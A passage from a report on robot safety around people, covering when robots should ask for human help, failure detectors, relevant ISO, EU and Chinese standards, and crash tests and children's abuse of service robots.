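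The group compared its method with two older ways of collecting takeovers. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they think it necessary. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for a takeover when several networks trained for the same task produce conflicting actions. The table shows the average share of each run that needed human intervention, counting each spoken or written question as one step.

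| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures understate the effort HG-DAgger requires, because they leave out the time the person spends watching the robot. They may also understate the effort of answering questions, since someone may need much longer than one step of the robot's movement to understand a question.

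After training on the takeovers, the robot succeeded with 80% of the ambiguous cup instructions, up from 65%. However, it no longer asked for takeovers in those trials, and its wrong actions rose from two to four out of 20, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A robot that learns from takeovers will usually ask for fewer of them, so people may not catch the mistakes it still makes. Designers should therefore count wrong actions separately from successes after each round of training. Gao and colleagues also recommend validating newly trained models before releasing them to robots.

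Takeovers would be harder to interpret in care work. If a carer opens the robot's hand, the robot can record the movement but not the reason. The person receiving care may have been in pain, or the carer may have been in a hurry. Asking the carer why afterwards would make the example more useful. The robot also learns nothing from mistakes that happen when nobody is there to take over.

### Asking under a daily limit

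People will stop answering a robot that asks too many questions. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot to ask questions within a daily budget. A model interprets camera images, the time of day and a record of earlier days, then proposes what the person is trying to do and what help they need. A smaller trained network decides whether to ask the person about either. Once the robot has used up the day's budget, it has to act on its best guess.

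The group tested several versions of the robot with ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Each simulated day had 12 hourly decision points. The best trained versions asked many questions early on and often asked fewer as their records grew. They were more accurate than versions that never asked. A version that followed written instructions with two examples asked most often, but its extra questions did not consistently make it more accurate.

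The main version learned by trial and error. It earned 1 point for correctly acting without asking and lost 1 point for wrongly doing so. Each question cost c points, but a necessary question also earned 1 point. If p is the chance that acting alone would be right, the average rewards for a single decision are:

Acting alone: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Asking: (1 − p) − c

Asking is better than acting only when p, the robot's estimated chance of being right, is below (2 − c)/3, where c is the penalty for asking. Even with no penalty for asking, a robot following these rewards should act alone once it is more than two-thirds sure. That may be fine for fetching a mug, but a robot shouldn't let go of someone's arm while there is a one-in-three chance that they will fall. If the penalty were 100 points instead of 1 for a wrong action and 0.2 for a question, the robot would keep asking until it was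 about 98.8% sure.

He and colleagues judge the robots partly by dividing their accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per decision. This measure also undervalues caution. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question at every other decision scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

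Designers can also use an intervention budget to set the threshold for asking. Suppose a care robot has 200 encounters a day and its owner will answer four questions. The designers can rank past encounters by how unsure the model was and set the threshold so that only the most uncertain 2% trigger a question. The robot would still run out of questions on an unusual day, such as one with a birthday party.

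The designers can't set the error limit and the number of questions independently. If the robot needed help as often as KnowNo did in the kitchen tests, it would ask 134 questions a day and would reach a limit of four questions after about six encounters. To ask less without making more mistakes, it would need a better model or more information, such as a force reading.

PACT's rule that a robot guesses once it has used up its questions is reasonable for household chores, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. But when a robot is touching a person, questions about possible pain or danger should not count towards the limit, and if nobody can answer, the robot should take a default action suited to the situation.

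### Detecting failure inside the model

A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so it has no list of options for conformal prediction to shorten. Such models often succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes just before producing a movement, to estimate whether a run will fail.

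The detector is a network with only one or two layers. It learns from successful and failed runs, and a person has to label only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision. Its failure score changes over a run, so the alarm threshold does too. The group sets this threshold by applying a form of conformal prediction to successful runs.

The guarantee therefore limits false alarms. With a 10% limit, at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector could miss every failure and still satisfy it.

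The researchers measured how often a detector in simulation gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On tasks missing from its training data, the better version of *SAFE* averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative, which compared internal signals with stored examples. The researchers also tested the detector on a real robot arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks.

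The detector can sometimes raise an alarm before a failure occurs, but in two real examples it raised one only after the arm had stopped making progress or an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point can keep the robot from wasting time, but it would come too late to protect a person the robot had been holding.

The threshold also becomes less reliable the more later runs differ from the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such differences by adding clutter, changing the objects and rewording the instructions. They then ran the robot again and used the new runs to train and calibrate the detector.

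The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The scores come from tests on a real robot arm running two models, and are averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Method | Model π0 | Model π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Original *SAFE* detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Detector trained and calibrated on altered scenes | 0.54 | 0.81 |
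| Raising an alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on altered scenes helped with both models. With π0, though, raising an alarm every time had an F1 score of 0.73, higher than either detector. That score implies that about 58% of the test runs failed, and F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a detector correctly stays silent. A robot that raised an alarm every time would be useless in a home where threats are rare.

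Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways. They also had only 23 successful π0 runs for calibration, 14 in ordinary scenes and nine in altered ones. With so few runs, conformal prediction can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 24, however good the detector is.

A detector like this would also have trouble with people because researchers label a run as successful if the robot completes the task. A care robot that finishes washing someone who is crying and trying to pull away would meet that standard, so the detector could classify the person's distress as part of a normal run. The labels would also have to record how the person was treated.

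### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety filter that learns from examples can be wrong about situations unlike any of them. One remedy is for the filter to treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe and replace any movement that would lead into one. The robot can measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from the nearest example, or by how much several separately trained networks disagree about it.

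Robots may stop needlessly if they stop whenever their networks disagree or a situation is unfamiliar. EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement, required the most human intervention in all three tasks that Yuan and colleagues tested. They point out that networks may disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every suggested grasp would work. *SAFE* argues against treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because general-purpose robots often meet new tasks that they can do. The paper also tested two unfamiliarity detectors, adapted to learn from failures as well. These averaged 71% and 66% on new tasks, compared with 78% for the paper's own method.

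A new grandchild or a visitor in a motorcycle helmet would be unfamiliar to a home robot. A filter that froze the robot each time would make it a nuisance, and freezing could hurt anyone it was gripping. It would be better for the filter to limit the robot to small, reversible movements, such as easing its grip slightly while it asks what is wrong.

### When asking can prevent catastrophe

A robot can't safely learn by trial and error which actions cause irreparable harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study mathematically whether a robot can learn by asking a mentor instead. At each step, the robot either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the robot's overall chance is the product of the chances for each step.

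Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a robot either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into many groups, so that an answer about one group gives no information about the others. If the robot rarely asks, it has to guess in most groups, and the small risks accumulate. For example, 5,000 wrong guesses that each carry a 0.1% risk leave less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

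The second theorem shows that the robot can do much better under certain conditions. The mentor must behave consistently and answer at once. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Similar situations must also have similar safe actions. Formally, if the robot uses the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can change by at most:

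L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give a method whose extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero over time. The share of steps at which the robot asks shrinks towards zero too.

The method keeps a set of possible policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random moments. Before acting on a policy's suggestion, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor instead of acting.

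The share of steps on which the robot asks a question may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation and the robot takes T steps, the proof limits this share to roughly T^(−1/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. After a million steps, the limit is about 10% for n = 1 and 72% for n = 10. A robot might ask less often than this, but a description of two people struggling would need far more than ten numbers.

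We also can't expect the robot to become safer than its mentor. If the mentor thinks residents who shout are just being difficult, the robot will learn to ignore them.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to settings where actions can have permanent effects. They prove that a robot can learn to perform well while asking for help less and less often, again using a mentor and similarities between situations. This is closer to care work, where some mistakes, such as dropping someone, can't be undone.

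The assumption about similar situations is hardest to meet when a robot has to judge what people are doing. Two brothers wrestling for fun may look nearly identical on camera to two brothers fighting, but the two situations need opposite responses. The theory would still apply if the robot's measure of similarity included the brothers' intentions, but a robot that could measure their intentions wouldn't need to ask.

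### Applying these methods to people

None of the systems described here learned to stop or ask from examples of people under threat. Their robots handled toy food, cups and blocks, and did household chores. The fight detectors described earlier learned from examples of violence, but they only label videos and don't decide when a robot should ask.

A robot's calibration data may not match the new people it meets. The contact classifier built by Lippi and colleagues, for example, was less accurate for new people than for the person who had trained it. Customs also differ, so a robot calibrated in quiet households might stop constantly around a family that argues loudly over dinner, or miss the fear of someone who goes silent when frightened. Designers can add clutter to a table in minutes, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, but they can't recreate another family's habits that way.

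Recalibrating the robot in each home would help. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases with the person it will serve, who would explain what they meant. A family could label 100 ordinary cries, shouts and laughs this way. The robot would learn what is normal for them, but it would probably collect no examples of real danger.

Real danger is too rare to noticeably affect an overall error rate. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 threat in 10,000 encounters, a robot that misses every threat can still be right 99.99% of the time. To limit missed threats, designers have to calibrate on threats alone. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 threats to support a 5% limit on misses and at least 99 for a 1% limit. At 200 encounters a day, one robot would take about two and a half years to meet 19 threats.

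A fleet of 1,000 such robots would encounter that many threats in about a day, but designers would have to find them among a much larger number of false alarms and among the encounters that triggered no alarm. If designers used only the threats the robots had already detected, they would leave out the ones they most needed to learn about. Someone would also have to watch videos of people at their most vulnerable, many of whom never agreed to be watched.

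Researchers can't ethically frighten or injure people to collect more examples. They can use actors or simulations, although an actor's scream may differ from a real one. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation and calibrated it on a small set of real runs. It did better than one trained and calibrated on the real runs alone. A similar approach might train a robot on acted distress and calibrate it on recordings of real incidents, but their experiment involved moving objects, so the result may not carry over.

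Even a well-calibrated robot won't ask if it is confidently wrong. Suppose a child is being hurt, but the model gives a 97% probability that the children are playing. Only one explanation remains, so the robot carries on. Conformal prediction allows such errors as long as their rate stays within the limit.

The random questions in the method by Plaut and colleagues could eventually reveal a mistake that the robot makes confidently. If the robot checked 1% of its encounters at random, it would ask about two extra questions a day, but it would take almost two years on average to check a mistake that happened once a week. Random checks are useful for improving the model, but too slow to protect the person in front of the robot.

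Asking also fails if an attacker or a frightened victim lies, so the robot should still have a remote operator check the pictures, as it would before calling the police.

The most dependable protection against a confident misreading is a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a force above a fixed limit, the word "stop", or a person steadily pulling away. If a robot is holding an older person's forearm and they say "let go", the robot should start to ease its grip as soon as its sensors show that it isn't carrying their weight, even if the model is 99% sure that they are comfortable.

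## What safety standards and laws require

Safety standards offer little help to designers who want a robot to ease its grip when someone says "let go." Most list hazards and require the maker to reduce each risk to an acceptable level, which leaves the choice of default action largely to the designer. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but authorities in the European Union presume that a machine built to an officially listed standard meets the matching legal requirements.

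Which standards and laws apply depends on the robot's body and where it works. The table is current as of December 2026, except for the ISO 13482 and ISO 25785-1 entries, which reflect ISO's listings from June.

| Robot and place | Document | Status | Default action or limit | Public and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm in a workplace | ISO 10218:2025 | Published February 2025 | Emergency, protective and normal stops; distance or force limits near people | No, working adults only |
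| Service or care robot in a home, shop or care home | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current; new edition in final draft | Stopping functions; control of speed, force and stability | Yes, any age or ability |
| Balancing robot in a workplace | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Not settled | No |
| Robots without a standard of their own | ISO 25874 | Working draft | Not settled | Yes, for service robots |
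| Service robot in North America | UL 3300 | In use | Depends on the robot's hazards | Yes, including education and entertainment robots |
| Autonomous mobile machine in the EU | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Remote command to stop or move to a safe position | Yes |
| Humanoid in China | Six national standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Advised maximum of 0.5 m/s near people | One speed for everyone |
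| Humanoid in China | Nine mandatory standards | Proposed December 2026 | User's consent before intimate contact | Yes, including childcare |

### Industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool on the arm and the space around it. Most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the separation formula and the contact force limits, went into Part 2, because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the job as well as the machine. For example, an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. This is also why the new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot".

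The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the United States and Canada adopt ISO 10218 as national standards. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that Europe has also adopted both parts of the standard.

The first part of ISO 10218 doesn't cover a care robot holding an older person's forearm. It excludes healthcare robots, consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and any robot that lifts or carries people. Its requirements are based on the assumption that everyone nearby is a working adult. A maker can still borrow its methods, but a care robot can't comply with the standard because it falls outside the scope.

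The standard applies to an arm mounted on a moving base, but it does not cover hazards from the base's movement. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots, which also excludes the public from its scope. The United States is further ahead. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a new part of the American standard that sets out the duties of companies using such robots.

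### Service and care robots

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots used among the public. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots for users of any age or capability, so it includes children and frail older people (ISO, 2014). ISO has also issued guidance with worked risk assessments, including some for robots that physically assist a person.

National standards bodies voted on a draft of a new edition of ISO 13482 in late 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. ISO's catalogue entry for that draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already calls the new edition "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be. A maker should check which edition is in force before designing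 to either.

The new edition of ISO 13482 extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots more broadly, including commercial ones. ISO's 2024 draft has clauses on stopping, braking, speed, force, loss of power and moving a robot in an emergency. The last of these could be very important to someone pinned under a robot that has switched itself off. The draft excludes medical robots, so a machine that lifts patients in a hospital may come under medical-device rules, while a similar machine in a private home comes under ISO 13482.

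In North America, makers also have to consider UL 3300, a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek presents it as a counterpart to ISO 13482 and says makers should plan for both.

### Balancing robots and the gap in public places

It is less clear which safety standard covers a humanoid in a shopping centre. ISO 25785-1 will be the first ISO safety standard specifically for robots that may fall without power, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A humanoid that an operator fully controls in a festival crowd would be outside the standard for both reasons.

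ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage with at least one more round of voting to come, although some articles describe it as already published. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard will appear in mid-2028 if the group keeps to it. Some of the confusion may come from a different new international standard for walking robots, which Jin (2026) reports on in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*. That standard tests how well robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, and a robot could do this very well and still be dangerous to stand next to.

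ISO directs makers of non-industrial robots to ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of its new edition has clauses on stability, including while a robot is travelling, carrying a load or recovering from a collision. But no standard for public places is designed around the risk that a robot may fall on someone when it is switched off. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, robots' emotional influence and their use by untrained people. Prather led the IEEE study group on humanoids, which, according to The Robot Report, wanted new standards on subjects including stability tests and the behaviour of falling robots.

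ISO 25874, the planned common standard, is still a working draft and probably won't close this gap soon. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes it as a set of requirements shared by industrial and service robots, including service robots for people of any age or ability. But it excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, and robots that lift or transport people. Where a general standard conflicts with one for a specific type of machine, the specific one normally takes precedence.

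Companies are already selling humanoid robots while committees are still working on the standards. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), which carries a statement by the International Federation of Robotics, reports that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work in 2025.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is legally binding on makers who sell machines in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive, and protects consumers as well as workers.

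The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, which can travel and work without an operator's constant attention, to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor may stop a machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but only if its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area where it moves and works, directly or through something like a camera. Machines must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, and they must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

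The requirement to see the area is sensible. Self-driving taxis come under other laws, but in the Cruise crash, a supervisor who had looked at the camera showing the woman's legs would have had a strong reason to leave the car where it was.

These commands suit a tractor or a warehouse vehicle better than a robot with hands, because stopping doesn't loosen a grip. Opening the hand might count as moving the robot to a safe state, but the maker would have to build in that command and make sure the robot couldn't drop anyone. The regulation also sets no deadline for the supervisor's response, so the robot still needs its own default action.

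Standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation's requirements. A Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), links the planned European version of ISO 25785-1 to the same regulation.

### China's humanoid standards

China is writing standards specifically for humanoid robots, and much faster than ISO. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

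The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they advise a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second when a humanoid is close to people. At that speed, a robot that took 1.1 seconds to stop, the worst case that Ding and colleagues measured, would travel at most 55 centimetres before stopping. This is an improvement on walking at full speed, but it does not address falls, and the advised speed is the same whether the person nearby is an engineer or a toddler.

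The other figures mostly concern competence. A humanoid must be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, and one arm must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object. A 90% success rate may be good enough for handling boxes, but it would be too low for catching hold of a stumbling person.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry went further and proposed nine mandatory standards. The one on ethics would require robots to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, keep reminding people that they are dealing with a robot, limit excessive emotional companionship and provide a single control that switches off their emotional mode, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The other eight include standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and data recording, according to *China wants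 humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). All nine are still proposals, and the public has until 9 December to comment.

Requiring consent in advance is a good rule for hugs, but it is harder to apply to care. Someone whose knees are giving way can't stop to give permission, so a care robot would need permission for such emergencies beforehand. A resident with dementia may agree to a touch at breakfast and be terrified by the same touch at bath time, so the robot also has to respond when someone withdraws consent, which they may do by pulling away without a word. A consent rule would not have prevented the hug in Xi'an if a malfunction caused it, because a malfunctioning robot may not wait for consent.

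A separate set of guidelines comes closer to specifying a default action. On 30 November, China's science ministry told developers to build in ways for people to take control of a robot and suspend, adjust or end what it is doing (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). Being able to adjust an action matters most when it is half finished, as in a lift.

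### Presence and intention

Standards cover detecting people much more thoroughly than judging what those people are doing. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 divides environmental sensing into sensing objects and sensing the surface the robot travels on. Neither category would distinguish two brothers wrestling from two brothers fighting, because both pairs would count as the same obstacle.

Three other clauses relate more closely to misreading a social situation. One covers mental stress. Another covers people's awareness of robots, which would be relevant to the humanoid in Macau that waited where a woman couldn't see it. The third covers autonomous decisions and actions, as did a clause in ISO's 2014 edition. That subject is so broad that a maker could assess dozens of wrong decisions, such as picking up the wrong cup, without considering whether the robot might mistake fear for excitement.

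The EU Machinery Regulation may have the most relevant legal wording. Where relevant, makers of machines that learn and have some autonomy must design them to respond to people adequately and appropriately, including through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movements. The machines must also communicate what they are about to do, and why, in a way that operators understand. Another provision requires makers to take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. These provisions arguably cover social misreading, since a robot could hardly respond appropriately to a person it had completely misread. But they set no error rate or test, and they list gestures and expressions as ways for the machine to respond, not as signals it must interpret.

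The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot could probably check whether a child is frightened in order to avoid hurting them, but it probably could not check which children are bored.

China's new standards require at least 95% accuracy when a humanoid extracts and combines information for its decisions. Beijing Daily doesn't say that this figure covers reading people's intentions. If it did, and each encounter counted as one judgment, a robot with 200 encounters a day could misread ten and still meet the requirement.

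Standards for robots' social behaviour are at a very early stage. HRI4Humanoids, a working group on interaction between people and humanoids, is surveying experts about personal distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, tone of voice and timing. Most of these cues help people tell play from a fight, but the group aims to standardise terms and specifications for how robots behave. Its work may therefore improve how robots act around people before it improves how well they judge social situations.

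A useful standard could set a time limit for the robot to release someone who pulls away steadily while it is carrying none of their weight. Testers could check this with a dummy and a force gauge. This would limit the damage from a misreading, and the standard wouldn't have to define what a fight looks like or require proof that the robot never misreads a situation.

### How strict the rules should be

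Makers have some reason to fear rules that they can meet only by building a useless robot. Under the separation formula, a care robot expecting a running child had to stay still whenever someone was within 1.1 metres, so it couldn't hand anybody a cup. Keeping a helpful robot off the market also harms people who live alone and can't get out of bed without help. A strict rule can also be wrong for some robots. If a regulator required every robot to cut its power in an emergency, which would be reasonable for many fixed arms, humanoids would fall over.

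The robotics federation lists safety standards, high costs and the lack of a strong business case among the challenges that limit the spread of humanoids. In the same statement, it calls standardised safety essential, so its complaint seems to be at least partly that the standards are unfinished. Makers can't easily design for the rules of 2028 if they don't know what those rules will be.

Some makers want standards and help to write them. Roberta Nelson Shea works for Universal Robots and leads the ISO group responsible for ISO 10218. She told The Robot Report that the new edition would make it easier for companies to use robots with confidence. E Lei, whose Beijing robotics centre led the drafting of China's movement standard, told Beijing Daily that its figures are minimum requirements and that clear safety limits would help robots work in more places. The drafters settled on the figures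 in discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users.

That arrangement gives manufacturers a conflict of interest. Unitree, which made the humanoids in the Tianjin and Macau incidents, is one of three makers that Stan names as helping to draft China's ethics standard. A manufacturer's engineers know best how its robots fail, but the company benefits from minimum requirements that its current products already meet. Independent testers and people who use care robots should also help set the figures.

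Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that the rules lag behind the machines and that there is much less research on standards than on physical safety. Safety experts who want proof of safety before robots are used in public can cite this lag. Prather urgently calls for new frameworks. Robots in public also put different people at risk than robots in factories do. A worker beside an industrial arm has had training and can often ask for a guard or refuse the job, while a child at a festival has not agreed to any risk.

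Testing can't easily prove that a robot is safe enough. If a robot gets through n encounters without seriously hurting anyone, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious harm is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes 3 million harmless encounters, which 100 robots with 200 encounters a day could complete in 150 days. But at a rate of one in a million, a fleet of 1,000 such robots would seriously hurt someone every five days on average. To show that the fleet would do so less than once in 500 days, testers would need 300 million harmless encounters, or about four years with all 1,000 robots running. By then, the robots would have been tested on the public, and their software would have changed many times.

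A laboratory can measure in weeks whether a humanoid stays upright when someone presses stop, whether its hand opens when a dummy's arm pulls away, and how hard it lands when it falls. It seems reasonable for regulators to be strict about these before a robot goes near the public, and to allow more freedom over tasks in which the worst likely mistake is a dropped cup. It is much harder to establish in a laboratory whether a robot can tell distress from excitement. Until there is a convincing test for this, robots that hold or lift people should start with few users and a trained person within reach, and makers should have to report every injury and near miss before they add more users.

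## Tests and accidents with children and crowds

A trained person can stay close to a care robot's first few users, but in a shopping centre, children run up to a robot in groups, often without an adult. Some block its way or hit it, and researchers in Japan and South Korea have tested how the robot should respond.

### When children hit robots

Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, where children persistently obstructed it, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. They used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs, and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move so that the robot could estimate how likely nearby children were to become abusive. If the risk was high, the robot left for places with adults before anyone hit it. Children abused it less often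 when it did this.

Leaving may not work as well once a child has started hitting the robot. In an interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, Jason Choi of the South Korean company Naver Labs said that earlier robots had failed to restrain children by warning them or escaping, because these reactions made the children more curious. Naver had tried warning sounds on its own service robot, AROUND, without much success. The Japanese robot may have done better because it left early and went towards adults. A child who is already hitting a robot may treat its escape as a game of chase.

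*Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot tortoise large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. When vibration sensors in its shell detect that a child has hit, kicked or lifted it, it pulls in its head and legs, turns off its lights and does nothing for 14 seconds. The researchers told the children about this beforehand. They expected it to discourage such treatment because children would find a hiding tortoise dull.

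Children abused Shelly, a robot tortoise, significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it didn't hide. Shortening the time to 7 seconds increased the abuse, because the children treated the hiding as a reward. At 28 seconds they got bored and left. Some of the effect came from other children, who wanted to keep playing and complained to whoever had made the tortoise hide. IEEE Spectrum doesn't report how many children took part or how large the reduction was, so these times are a poor guide for other robots.

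The 7-second result still makes it harder to choose how long a robot should freeze. Freezing for about five seconds is sensible after a false alarm among adults, but children may find it funny and hit the robot again to see it repeated. A robot that stops because a child hit it should probably stay still and dull for longer, if it isn't blocking anyone's way.

The robot also shouldn't assume the blows are hostile. Choi cites interviews by Nomura and colleagues in which most children who had abused a robot gave curiosity, enjoyment or other children's behaviour as their reason. In Naver's tests, most children aged two to four didn't understand that hitting the robot was wrong until their parents told them. A child may also hit a robot because it is standing on their foot, so the robot should check that it isn't pinning anyone before it freezes for longer.

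### Crash tests with a child dummy

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled mobility device called Qolo into a child dummy and an adult dummy at a Swiss car-testing centre. The child dummy weighed 15 kilograms and stood about 1 metre tall, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man. Qolo weighed 60 kilograms by itself, similar to some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger.

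They scored blows to the head with the head injury criterion (HIC), which car makers also use:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and the score is the highest value for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent jolt count for much more than a long, gentle one. The car industry and playground designers treat scores below about 500 as acceptable for children.

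| Speed of impact | Child's head injury score | Child's risk of serious chest injury | Adult's risk of a broken shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | Not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | Not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 32% (60 kg robot) or 51% (133 kg) | 33.2% |

Doubling the speed from 1.5 to 3.1 metres per second raised the child's head injury score about twelvefold. At the higher speed, the estimated risk of a serious injury was 14% for the child's head and 20% for the neck.

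The same bumper that hits an adult on the shin can hit a small child in the chest or face, which is one reason limits based on adults are a poor guide to children's safety. The fastest chest impacts peaked at nearly 1,300 newtons, more than four times the limit for brief contact with an adult worker's chest.

Data on injured children is so scarce that Paez-Granados and Billard scaled risk curves from adult men to fit the child dummy. The chest curves cover broken ribs, but a blow can damage a child's internal organs without breaking a rib. The 32% and 51% risk figures are therefore rough estimates, and the true risk could be higher.

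Making the robot lighter would help less than one might expect. In a collision, the masses of the robot and the child act together like a single mass:

m = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_child)

In a collision with a 15-kilogram child, the effective mass is 12 kilograms for the lighter robot and 13.5 for the heavier one, although the heavier robot weighs more than twice as much. The peak forces on the chest were almost identical. Simulated blows to the head showed the same pattern, and reducing the robot's weight helped little until it fell below about 10 kilograms.

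Soft covers help much more. In the simulations, a rubber surface reduced the head injury score by up to 93% compared with hard nylon, while stiff carbon fibre increased the level of injury by 15%. Covers also help when the robot has stopped, because the force of the first blow depends on how fast the child and the robot approach each other. A child who runs into a motionless robot at 3 metres per second hits it about as hard as in the fastest tests. Even a care robot that stops in time therefore needs padding at the height of a child's head.

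The falls were dangerous at every speed. After 7 of the 14 impacts with the child dummy, the dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough for a serious injury to be more likely than not. The same happened in one of three falls by the adult dummy. A dummy can't put out its hands or step back to catch its balance, so real people would probably fall less often. But a robot that nudges a toddler within every limit on contact force can still knock them over, and those limits don't account for the head impact that can follow.

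Paez-Granados and Billard recommend keeping the relative speed of a collision below about 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second. A robot can't keep to that limit by itself if a child is running at twice that speed. In their simulations, a blow to the head at 0.15 metres per second put a small child at risk of concussion. That threshold seems too strict, since toddlers bump into tables faster than that every day, and the slowest physical test was at 1 metre per second.

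One proposal is that robots recognise children and older people and slow down near them. A robot could do this without estimating age by slowing down near anyone whose head is level with its hard parts. This rule would also cover people in wheelchairs and adults bending down to tie a shoe.

### Seeing a crouching child

A robot must detect children before it can slow down for them. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of cleaning robots in a park and a pedestrian underpass. In the park tests, engineers checked whether a robot's camera could detect a five-year-old standing and squatting, a hiking pole, and the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot detected them in most cases but missed the grill leg at least once.

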